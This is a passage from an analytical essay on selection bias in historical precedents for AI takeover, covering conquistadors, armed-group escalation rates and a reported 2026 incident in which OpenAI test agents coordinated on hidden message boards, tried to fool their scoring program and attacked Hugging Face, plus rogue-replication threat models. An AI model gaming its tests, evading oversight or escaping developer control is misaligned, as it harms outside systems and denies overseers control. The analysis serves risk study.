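In a letter to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, Pape defended a different claim, that occupation "appears a necessary condition" for a suicide campaign. Researchers can test a claim like this with successes alone, because an outcome never happens without its necessary conditions. Only a success without the condition can refute the claim, and one is enough. For example, 91 groups escalated without a sponsor, including serious insurgencies such as Peru's Shining Path and Nepal's Maoists, so sponsorship is not necessary for civil war.

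It is much harder to confirm a necessary condition than to refute one. Pape's evidence was that all 16 major suicide campaigns since 1980 had involved occupation. With a sample of 16, the true share of campaigns without occupation could still be as high as 17%, using the same 95% bound as for samples with no escalations. Ashworth and colleagues imagine someone applying Pape's method in 1986, when the only attackers on record were the Lebanese Shia group Hezbollah and one unidentified group. Shia extremism would have looked like a necessary condition until the Tamil Tigers, who were not religious, carried out their first suicide attack in 1987. In their rejoinder, Ashworth and colleagues also count 50 suicide attacks in Pakistan after Pape's data ended, and argue that these refute his condition too.

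Pape calculated that all 16 campaigns would involve occupation by chance less than once in 55,000 times, but he gave each campaign a 50% chance, as in a coin flip. That would be reasonable only if half of all terrorist campaigns involved occupation. If 90% did, 16 in a row would happen about 19% of the time. Ashworth and colleagues make the point with a medical examiner who finds that all 16 people who died in a city last week drank water, as everyone who survived did too.

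A condition can therefore be necessary and still be useless as a warning. As the rejoinder puts it, a person has to leave the house to be hit by a bus, but staying home for that reason would be a mistake. Weapons are probably necessary for a rebellion, but nearly all the failed groups had them too.

A single coding error could also make a necessary condition appear unnecessary, for example if a historian records a sponsored rebellion as unsponsored. Sekhon notes that scholars still disagree about how much case selection matters in testing for necessary causes, partly because they disagree about which cases are relevant.

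Studying only successes is also a sensible way to learn how groups grew. Geddes considers such studies ideal for working out the details of a process and suggesting possible causes, as long as researchers test those causes on other cases. Someone who wants to know how Castro's 20 survivors became an army has to study Castro. A historian risks error when generalizing from how he did it to what usually works.

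Finally, a single success, such as Museveni's victory in Uganda, shows that a group of 26 men can take a state, but it doesn't show how many such groups fail.

### Choosing failures that could have succeeded

Researchers who include failures must decide which ones. Most countries in most years had no social revolution, including the United States in 1900, but few people would expect those cases to reveal much about the causes of revolution. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) proposed including a negative case only if the outcome was possible there.

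They made the rule more practical with two tests. A case is relevant if at least one of the suspected causes was present, and irrelevant if it had a feature already known to rule out the outcome. In a study of rebel victories, a failed group with foreign weapons or a safe base would be relevant, but a group that never wanted to take power or territory would not.

Including irrelevant failures can make a cause look stronger than it is. Suppose Rubin and Malone's data also included 1,000 street gangs with no foreign sponsor and no interest in fighting the government. The escalation rate for groups without a sponsor would fall from 9.6% to 4.7%, while the rate for sponsored groups would stay at 52%. Sponsored groups would then appear 11 times as likely to escalate as unsponsored ones, instead of about five times.

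Excluding too many failures is just as dangerous. A researcher convinced that rebels need foreign help might drop all the unsponsored failures, arguing that they never had a chance. That would be wrong, because 91 unsponsored groups did escalate. The reason for excluding a case therefore must not depend on the theory being tested.

The rule is easiest to use when outcomes are clearly possible or impossible. *Negative Case Selection* argues that it is less practical for theories about probabilities and for causes that vary by degree. This makes the rule hard to apply to most new armed groups, whose chances of success differ by degree. A band of 30 men in a country with a strong army could conceivably take power, but its chances may be one in a million, and no obvious cut-off separates it from a band with a chance of one in a thousand.

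The rule is also meant for testing causes, not for calculating base rates. A government that has found a new group usually cannot tell whether the group has any chance of succeeding, so its forecast has to include the hopeless cases. When researchers testing a cause disagree about which failures were hopeless, they can run the analysis with and without the disputed cases, as Rubin and Malone did with environmental and anarchist groups.

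## Checking how historical cases are chosen in arguments about AI takeover

Arguments about AI takeover often rest on a few famous conquests. In the best-known example, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s to argue that a small force with modest advantages can occasionally conquer a far larger society, so takeover by a small AI is less implausible than some people think. His cases show that such a conquest is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often one happens, because he counted almost none of the expeditions that failed.

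### Three conquerors

Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, was answering a view he had heard from other people who think about AI. They assumed that an AI starting in a laboratory with few resources would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over, which would require godlike powers.

He offered three counterexamples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and two years later took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men, seized the emperor Atahualpa in an ambush and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

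None of these conquerors had overwhelming technology. Men in steel armour still died. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo pointed out that their guns took two minutes to reload. He thought they won by combining somewhat better weapons with diplomatic and strategic skill learned from earlier conquests. Such a conqueror can defeat opponents one at a time, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

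Kokotajlo's own figures show how much Cortés's local allies mattered. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The Spaniards were around 1% of the attacking army. This fits Kokotajlo's argument that a force can start small and gather strength, but it makes "500 men conquered an empire" a misleading summary.

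Many historians now reject that summary. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and says scholars have spent centuries asking the wrong question, how a few Spaniards defeated huge armies. One of the eight, by Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. The Tlaxcalans, for example, joined the Spaniards to use them against the Aztecs, though they misjudged what the Spaniards would do next.

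### The defence against cherry-picking

Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of cherry-picking. He agreed that history is full of great conquerors, but thought that three from the same small region within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence. He also argued that the conquistadors' successes were not a few among many failures, since the Americas had only two great empires and there was only one Indian Ocean. And he had predicted, knowing about Cortés and Pizarro, that the period would contain similar stories. He then searched for one and found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of.

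The shared region is good evidence that these men had some advantage, but it also makes the cases less than independent. *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza 1992) shows that capturing the local ruler and governing through him had been the standard Spanish method since the conquest of the Canary Islands. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out. Because the three conquerors used and passed on one method, their cases provide less evidence than if each had worked out his own.

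The successful prediction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo searched for another success. If 50 other expeditions left Spain and Portugal in those decades, and each had a one in ten chance of succeeding, there would be a 99.5% chance of at least one more success. If each had an even chance, another success would be practically certain. So we can't tell from Albuquerque's success whether the success rate was high or fairly low. His success does count against the idea that those of Cortés and Pizarro were flukes, because with a success rate of 1%, the chance of another success would be only 39%.

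The remaining claim is that there were few failures. When someone at the June talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If that guess were right, Cortés and Pizarro would be two successes in 8 to 14 attempts, or 14% to 25%. He could reasonably exclude parties that never found an empire to conquer, but some of the failed expeditions attacked rich or populous places.

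The table lists some of the better-known attempts. An attempt counts as a success if the invaders took their main target and held it for at least ten years.

| Leader, target and date | What happened | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Aztec Empire, 1519–21 | Took the capital with a large army of local allies | Yes |
| Pedro de Alvarado, Guatemala, 1524 | Founded a lasting colony, despite long Maya resistance | Yes |
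| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida, 1528 | Landed about 300 men, of whom four are known to have survived | No |
| Pizarro, Inca Empire, 1532 | Took the capital, though resistance lasted until 1572 | Yes |
| Alvarado, Quito, 1534–35 | Lost many people in the Andes and handed his forces to rivals | No |
| Pedro de Mendoza, Río de la Plata, 1536 | Most of the expedition died within a year | No |
| Hernando de Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | De Soto and many of his men died without founding a colony | No |
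| Pedro de Valdivia, Chile, 1540 | Founded a lasting colony with about 150 men | Yes |
| Albuquerque, Goa, 1510 | Took the city, lost it and retook it the same year | Yes |
| Albuquerque, Malacca, 1511 | Took the city | Yes |
| Albuquerque, Aden, 1513 | Attacked with about 2,500 men, but the defenders drove them off | No |
| Albuquerque, Hormuz, 1507 and 1515 | Failed to keep it the first time and succeeded the second | Yes |
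| Martim Afonso de Melo, a foothold in China, 1522 | The Chinese fleet beat his ships | No |

Seven of the 13 succeeded, but these are the expeditions historians have written most about, so this is not a base rate. Kicza explains that when an expedition reached rich new territory, its members sent an agent to Spain to claim it, and the crown might first hear of the venture when he arrived. Small expeditions that failed before finding such territory had no claim to make, so they are harder to find in the records. Kicza also says that conquering expeditions had little success against the desert, mountain and jungle peoples on the frontiers of the empire. The real success rate in the Americas was probably well below the table's.

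### Alvarado in the Andes and Albuquerque at Aden

Alvarado's second expedition is the most useful failure to compare with Pizarro's success. He had been Cortés's lieutenant in Mexico and conquered much of Guatemala, so he had all the experience that Kokotajlo thought important. According to Lovell's *The Conquest That Never Was* (2026), Alvarado took a massive fleet and army to seize Quito, in the north of the Inca Empire. Many of his people, including Indigenous captives he had brought from Central America, died crossing a snowbound pass. When the survivors came down, they found that Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro had got there first.

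Better weapons and a veteran commander were therefore not enough. In *Conquest of the Incas*, Lakeman (2025) gives the leaders of the two great conquests much of the credit for making the most of their technology. Kokotajlo doubted that exceptional commanders could be the whole explanation, because one small region would not produce so many. But if dozens of commanders tried, the few who won, and whom people remember, would tend to be unusually able or lucky.

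Alvarado's failure did not help the Incas, however, because other Spaniards took Quito. A sailor deciding whether to join an expedition in 1534 needed to know how often expeditions succeeded, but an Inca official needed to know the chance that any of them would succeed, which was much higher. The conquistadors look less formidable than Kokotajlo suggested if we count expeditions, but counting empires supports him, because the two largest empires in the Americas both fell.

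The Portuguese record is more mixed. Kokotajlo wrote that Albuquerque had completed his plan to control the strategic ports by 1513, but Albuquerque failed that year to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. In *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, de Jesus (2021) argues that the early Portuguese advantage came mainly from ships and faded on land. In 1547 Governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men near Broach, in western India, to face about 5,000 troops under the sultan of Gujarat. The Gujaratis fell back, and Castro stopped chasing them when he realised that they were luring him away from his boats. The technological gap had also closed. In 1546 a Portuguese official identified more than 130 Portuguese cannon in the kingdoms around Cochin.

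North Africa is a harder test of the argument from region and period. According to the Asian Review of Books's review of *Empires of the Weak*, by the political scientist Jason Sharman, the Portuguese and the Habsburgs committed large amounts of men and money to North Africa but gained little. They were the same conquerors in the same century, and they had far more support from home.

Sharman also argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. If they usually avoided wars they expected to lose, even a complete list of their wars would make them look stronger than they were.

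### The dispute over disease

Readers quickly objected that epidemics had caused the defeat of the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox struck Tenochtitlan only after its people had driven Cortés out, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. For a time Kokotajlo limited the essay's conclusion to periods of chaos and disruption. He removed that limit after reading three long history books, which he thought vindicated him.

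He had also written down predictions before reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two conquests. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he gave an 80% chance that he would come to believe Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. Afterwards he judged that he had been right and that Cortés's chance might even have been above 50%. Recording predictions in advance protects well against hindsight bias, but he marked his own answers, and 10% is a low threshold. The prediction would still have come true if an epidemic had decided the war by raising Cortés's chances from 15% to 90%.

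The prediction about Peru has a different problem. Kokotajlo expected to conclude that Pizarro would have done just as well if the Inca population had simply been smaller and the civil war had still happened, and Prescott's account supported this. But the epidemic had helped start the civil war, so the comparison still includes one of the main ways disease helped Pizarro.

Kokotajlo's best reply is that disease did not help Albuquerque. That is true, but Albuquerque captured ports without overthrowing the empires inland. The only one of the three cases without an epidemic is also by far the smallest conquest. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, another review of Sharman's book, makes the same contrast between the Americas, where Europeans won large land empires and disease was decisive, and Africa and Asia, where they mostly held coastal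 footholds.

Robert Clive is a stronger example for Kokotajlo's argument. He won control of Bengal for the British East India Company in 1757 after persuading the commander of the opposing army to change sides. No epidemic helped him, although his company had been trading in India for well over a century.

Recent historians give each side some support. According to Dyck, R. Alan Covey's history of the Inca conquest gives less weight to technology and disease and more to the Andean soldiers who fought beside the Spaniards. That helps Kokotajlo's case against the critics who attributed everything to smallpox. But the historians Dyck reviews are also trying to escape Prescott's influence, so Prescott is a doubtful authority for settling the question.

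### Whether conquest is possible and how often it happens

Kokotajlo claimed only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". One true case is enough to prove that, and to disprove the belief that a force must begin with more power than its enemies to conquer them.

His further conclusion, that AI takeover is less implausible than people think, also depends on how often a much weaker force succeeds when it tries to conquer a stronger society. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that such a conquest is possible at all and thinks that, if it is, one attempt in ten works. Their estimate for any one attempt is 0.5%. Learning about Cortés should raise the 5% to 100%, which makes the estimate 10%. If they had instead thought that one attempt in a thousand works, the estimate would rise from 0.005% to 0.1%. It grows twentyfold either way, but we need the record of failures to tell whether 10%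 or 0.1% is closer to the truth, and we would still have to ask how well conquests carry over to AI.

### A collection of precedents for superintelligence

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 essay written with extensive help from AI, gathers many more historical cases. It describes thirteen ways superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could go wrong. For each, the author looked for precedents "where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm", and so chose cases by their outcome.

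The rule suits the essay's stated aim of showing that these fears extend familiar patterns and are not fantasies. But the conclusion makes a stronger claim, that people are taking on roles that history has shown to be "fatally exposed". We can't know how exposed a role is without counting the people who held it safely.

One of the essay's examples of takeover is the Bolsheviks, who seized telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations in Petrograd in 1917 before their divided rivals could respond. Communists also staged uprisings in Berlin in January 1919, in Hamburg in 1923 and in Tallinn in 1924, and the authorities crushed each one within about a week. A reader who knew only about Petrograd would greatly overestimate how often the method works.

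The chapter on mercenaries has ten examples of hired forces that turned on their employers or slipped out of their control. Only some of them took over, such as the Mamluks, slave soldiers who replaced the dynasty that had bought them in thirteenth-century Egypt. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, called off its march on Moscow within about a day in June 2023, and its leader died in a plane crash two months later. Carthage defeated its rebellious mercenaries after several years of war. The chapter leaves out hired soldiers who stayed loyal, like the Swiss Guards who have protected popes since 1506.

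One reader made a similar criticism in the comments, noting that most governments are not controlled by their national guard and that cancer and parasites have not stopped life from flourishing. The author agreed that including examples of successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

Another reader found that one of the cases was probably a legend. The essay says that Soviet factories with quotas measured in tons made a few enormous, useless nails. The story seems to come from a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. The essay's author, an economist, had heard it many times. Writers looking for vivid examples of a pattern are likely to pick up stories that people repeat because they fit the pattern so well.

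### Reassuring examples

A writer who wanted to reassure readers could use the same method. Blackbeard lasted about two years as a pirate. The Ugandan army broke up or drove out twelve rebel groups, and Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers. Health officials stopped the 2003 SARS outbreak after about 8,000 known cases. The Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, disrupted thousands of computers, but their operators had largely dealt with it within days. These examples are all true, and a reader might well conclude from them that people always get self-spreading threats under control.

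The list omits COVID-19, which killed millions, and Museveni's victory in Uganda. It shows only that threats of this kind can fail, which is not in dispute. If the twelve failures were the only attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 22%, but twelve cases chosen because they failed put no limit on that rate.

A rate is better than a list of cases, but the writer still has to choose a reference class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried many, including new species far more intelligent than existing ones, past inventions, governments and companies, and product defects. None consisted of rebels, pirates or conquistadors. Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, his starting estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimate of the share of today's human resources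 that AI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%.

The range is so wide that an advocate can get almost any answer by presenting one class as the natural one. People call it "reference-class tennis" when opposing sides do this. Freitas-Groff thinks the objection is informative but doesn't invalidate the method, because some classes are more plausible than others and readers can see from a full list which ones a high or low estimate depends on. His estimates become more worrying the more weight a reader gives to what humans have done to other animals. He gives reasons for and against each class, so readers who disagree with his weights can change them.

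### Checks for a historical analogy

A reader can test an analogy of this kind without being a historian.

1. Decide whether the writer is claiming that something can happen or that it is likely. Only the second claim needs a rate.
2. Find out how the writer found the cases. A search for conquests will turn up conquests. A list that somebody made for another purpose, such as the expeditions that a colonial governor licensed, is a better starting point, provided the writer follows every entry to its end.
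3. Look for the closest failure, ideally one with similar people, weapons and targets. If it shared the trait that supposedly explains the success, as Alvarado's expedition did, the explanation is incomplete.
4. Ask what counts as success. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556. They succeeded if the test is holding a colony for a generation and failed if it is keeping one.
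5. Check whether the cases are separate. The 2026 collection includes Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese, so someone who reads it after Kokotajlo's essay has not found three more precedents.
6. Try writing the opposite list. If it takes an afternoon and looks just as convincing, neither list is good evidence of a rate.
7. Be suspicious of the odds, especially when the winners recorded them. Some Portuguese chroniclers wrote that about 100 of their countrymen held Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. de Jesus puts the attackers at 5,000 at most and the Portuguese at about 130, with the small army of Cochin fighting beside them.

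## Judging whether armed-group rates carry over to rogue AI

New armed groups often collapse because villagers inform on them, too few people join, the money runs out, the members fall out or the army kills the leader. If the same things would stop a rogue AI population, the fact that few armed groups escalate is some reason to expect most rogue AI populations to fail. Several of these causes look weaker for AI, but AI agents cannot run without computing hardware, which usually belongs to someone who can switch it off.

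Much of the evidence comes from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents in a test attacked an outside company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The AI company OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a given flaw. It meant each agent to work alone. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated at OpenAI's premises with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

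Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to use did not let anyone in. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They were trying to pass the test rather than to keep running after it ended.

The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July, and over 50 agents joined within a few hours. Hundreds turned to Hugging Face on the 11th. Early on the 12th a large share of the runs ended at once, for reasons METR does not know, and activity fell. Hugging Face cut the agents off on the 13th. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

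This was a breakout, meaning that agents acted on outside systems without permission. They broke into Hugging Face's servers while still depending on OpenAI's, like mutineers who still rely on the government for food and shelter. They did not achieve lasting independent survival, which would require them to keep running, say for a month, on computers that their developer could not switch off. METR's main findings do not include any agent moving its own model onto outside computers.

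METR's account covers only part of the incident. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that they compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, when METR's agreed study period ended.

### The usual causes of failure

In Uganda, a few informers could destroy a new rebel group. The agents had reason to inform, because they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, the company says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

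A conspiracy among copies of one model may be less likely to include an informer, because the copies tend to decide alike. Suppose each of 1,200 conspirators has a 1% chance of informing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody informs is about one in 170,000. If they all make the same decision, that chance is 99%. The July agents were between these extremes, because they had different tasks and OpenAI was testing several models.

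The same similarity could help a developer, because if it succeeded in training a model to report such plans, nearly every copy would be an informer. People outside the group can also report it, as Hugging Face did. But the July evidence suggests that informers inside the group would stop fewer AI populations than rebellions, which raises the rate at which AI populations grow.

Money probably matters less too, at least for capable agents. Rebels usually support their soldiers by raiding or taxing the district they live in. Agents draw no wages, but they use computing power whenever they work. An agent that could earn money online, through paid work or fraud, might pay for that power from anywhere. One that could not would run out of money faster than a guerrilla band, because it could not raid or tax a district for supplies.

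Many armed groups end because they split. METR found that the agents on the message board also sometimes came into conflict, when their rules for sharing tools and avoiding duplicate work broke down. But some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Armed groups often need pay, punishment or years of indoctrination to get their members to make such sacrifices.

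Other sets of AI agents might not cooperate this well. These agents had similar tasks and faced the same scoring program, so a general way to cheat would have helped all of them. Agents working for different customers, or built by rival companies, would have less in common. Cooperation probably raises the rate for copies of one model, but its effect is unclear for a mixed population.

The loss of a leader is easier to repair if another copy can take over. In the July attack, one agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. METR traced work by 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents back to it. The agent that started the board had chosen it as a successor. By 11 July, its share had fallen to about 5% as other coordinators became active.

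All the central coordinators METR identified in the attack stopped early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. This may be a case of a movement collapsing without its leaders, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, and the attack had produced little of use to them. METR's evidence can't show which explanation is right, but my guess is that the hardware caused the fall.

### Copying, speed and shared mistakes

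Most armed groups start small, and a run of bad luck can destroy a group of 30 men. Agents that copy themselves could quickly become too numerous for this to happen easily. In a standard model of population growth, each agent makes an average of r copies before somebody shuts it down, and each agent's fate is independent of the others'. If r is 1 or less, the population eventually dies out. If r is more than 1, a population that starts with n agents dies out with probability (1/r)ⁿ.

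| Copies made per agent (r) | Chance of survival from 1 agent | From 10 agents | From 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 61% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

Copying makes rogue AI agents much more likely to grow into a threat to states if they can replace the agents they lose. Otherwise, it only delays their defeat. Armed groups can also recruit, but each recruit takes time to find and may be an informer.

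The model stops working if one measure can shut down every copy. Suppose defenders have an 80% chance of finding such a measure, for example by closing a flaw that all the copies rely on. Then the chance that any agent survives is at most 20%, even with a million agents. A mistake that destroys rebels in one province may not affect those in the next, but identical agents may all make the same mistake.

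The July agents did share a mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they thought these answers would be useless because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not built that check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round it and attacked another company in the process.

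Speed mostly helps rogue AI agents. Many of the armed groups that reached civil war had a quiet first year, which gave governments time to notice them. According to the complaint, as reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 separate actions. A defence that depends on a person reading a report on Monday morning would have missed most of it. Automatic shutdowns could act as fast as the agents, but only if somebody has set them up beforehand.

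### Hardware and defenders

Rogue AI depends on hardware, which is the best reason to expect it to grow into a threat to states less often than armed groups do. A rebel who loses his base can escape into the forest, but an AI agent stops when its computer is switched off and can restart only if a copy exists elsewhere.

How much this protects people depends on how large a dangerous model has to be. *Algorithmic perfection*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers a model with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up an AI model), which could run on far more machines than the largest models can. In one scenario, such a model spreads rather like ILOVEYOU, an email worm that infected millions of computers in 2000. In a more hopeful scenario, a model that small is far from able to survive alone and a capable one needs much more computing power, so defenders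 could concentrate on a limited number of data centres.

People also run the power stations, networks and chip factories that the hardware needs. A small rogue population could live off these much as a criminal gang lives off a city. A population that brought down the economy would damage its own supplies, unless machines could already do the work these people do. This dependence makes the highest rungs of the ladder harder to reach, but does much less to stop a rogue population from surviving.

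Governments and companies will have their own AI, usually with far more hardware. *Algorithmic perfection* mentions a paper, cited by the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which implies that better AI would not give attackers a significant advantage over defenders. If that is right, better AI on both sides need not raise the rate.

METR's investigation shows both the value and the limits of such help. The transcripts were very long and numbered over a thousand, too many for its three investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits. They describe the agents as often unreliable. The automated search for falsified records found 96 affected transcripts but missed several other cases. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing when the attack happened, and defenders who use the same model as the attackers may share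 their blind spots.

Good tools also help only if people use them. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

### Disagreement about large rogue populations

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) found no decisive barrier to a large population of self-copying rogue AI agents, though METR's staff disagreed about how likely such a population was. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of these agents. METR still gave lower priority to a specific test for this threat and concentrated on broader abilities, such as adapting to new situations.

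A finding of "no decisive barrier" is compatible with a low chance of success. If agents had to get past five obstacles and had a 40% chance at each, only about 1% would get past all five, even though no single obstacle is decisive. Armed groups also face no decisive barrier to taking a state, and about 98% of those on record fail.

The 2024 analysis is also old by the standards of AI. METR's more recent work has given a lot of attention to "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, in which agents would use a company's own computers without permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that agents would do this because developers train them to be very aggressive about appearing to solve the problems they are given. Agents inside a company would start with the hardware that agents outside would have to buy or steal, but people at the company could switch it off.

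*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives only the personal view of one of the three Hugging Face investigators, goes further than their joint account and calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That could be true, but the July evidence shows more clearly that agents will coordinate than that they could survive without a developer's computers.

Other writers expect ordinary precautions to work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control advanced AI with tools such as monitoring, limited access and fail-safes. Self-copying agents were not their main subject, but if they are right, such populations would probably stay marginal. The California complaint also rejects "science fiction fantasies" about the July attack and blames a flawed test with poor oversight. However, the complaint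 is mostly about whether companies take precautions, rather than whether precautions work in principle.

At the other extreme, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a single system might get far enough ahead to take control of the world. On that view, it hardly matters that most escapes fail. Kokotajlo's conquistador examples support a milder version, in which a small force can win without starting out stronger than everyone else.

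A simple example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose 1,000 independent breakouts occur over several years, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to lasting survival. The chance of at least one survivor is 63%. If a surviving population has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk from the first survivor is about 0.6%. If it has a 50% chance, the risk is about 32%. Data on how many armed groups fail early are mainly useful for estimating the chance that at least one population survives.

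Armed groups also provide some evidence about what happens after survival, since some lasted for decades without coming close to power. But a surviving AI population might become ten times more capable by switching to a better model that somebody publishes, and rebel fighters can't improve that way. This is a reason to expect survival to be more dangerous with AI than with armed groups, though we can't estimate how much more dangerous from records of armed groups.

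### Counting the incidents of 2026

The incidents that companies have disclosed are the closest thing to a list of attempts, but the list has kept growing. OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents on 16 September, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Ten days later, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had interacted with several government websites in unexpected ways, and that a review was still under way. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). OpenAI disclosed four more incidents on 16 October, which involved financial, medical and government data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*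 (2026).

OpenAI rated two of these last incidents "critical", yet it took months to discover or disclose them. The armed groups missing from lists of rebels are nearly all failures, because people notice an army that fights and holds ground. But an AI population might survive because nobody noticed it, so a list of rogue AIs could be missing a success. The usual correction for missing failures would then push the estimate in the wrong direction.

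One of the figures that newspapers took from California's lawsuit appears in the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The state's press release gives the number as "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire.

The number of incidents OpenAI had made public is less certain. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) gives 27, which it attributes to the Attorney General's office, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) gives 28. Either way, the public knew of about a third of the incidents.

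Radar Digital also points out that a loss of control can happen without a successful attack on anyone else's systems. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the lawsuit singled the company out over "a challenge identified by every major AI lab".

Incidents at other companies give that reply some support. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These reports don't give a total number of incidents, because companies look for them in different ways and choose which to publish.

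Some incidents would also be hard to classify. If a test gave a model internet access and the model then attacked a real software project, the case would belong on a list of unauthorised attacks but not on a strict list of escapes.

No developer has reported a case of lasting independent survival. If there have been none, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the chance of survival per incident. The table applies the rule to several ways of counting incidents. The first row uses the exact formula because the 3/n rule fails when n is 1.

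| What counts as one attempt | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Hugging Face attack | 1 | 95% |
| An incident that OpenAI had disclosed | 27 | 11% |
| An incident that OpenAI reportedly admitted | 80 | 3.8% |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | about 700 | 0.4% |
| An agent that used the message board | about 1,200 | 0.25% |

The last two rows are wrong, though they look reassuring, because they treat the 1,200 agents as separate attempts. The agents shared one message board, and many stopped at the same moment. Counting them separately is like counting every pirate in the South China confederation as a separate rebellion.

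Even 80 probably overstates the number of independent incidents, because they all come from one company and several may have had the same cause, such as a badly isolated test. If the 80 incidents came from ten independent faults, the upper bound would be about 26%. The count of zero survivals is also uncertain, since the Attorney General says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. One overlooked survivor among the 80 would raise the bound from 3.8% to about 5.9%.

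A more basic problem is that these agents may never have tried to survive. Counting them would be like including street gangs in the success rate for rebels. They also ran on the computers of a company that could stop them, so their failure is weak evidence about agents that had already secured hardware elsewhere.

The models also keep changing, so a rate from the summer of 2026 could be too low for a more capable successor, or too high if OpenAI has fixed its testing. METR could not run new tests on the prototype that had mainly driven the July attack, and OpenAI said its researchers no longer had access to it either. METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst. A common log would do for AI roughly what Lewis's fieldwork did for Uganda, provided companies recorded the small failures too.

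### Worms and invasive species

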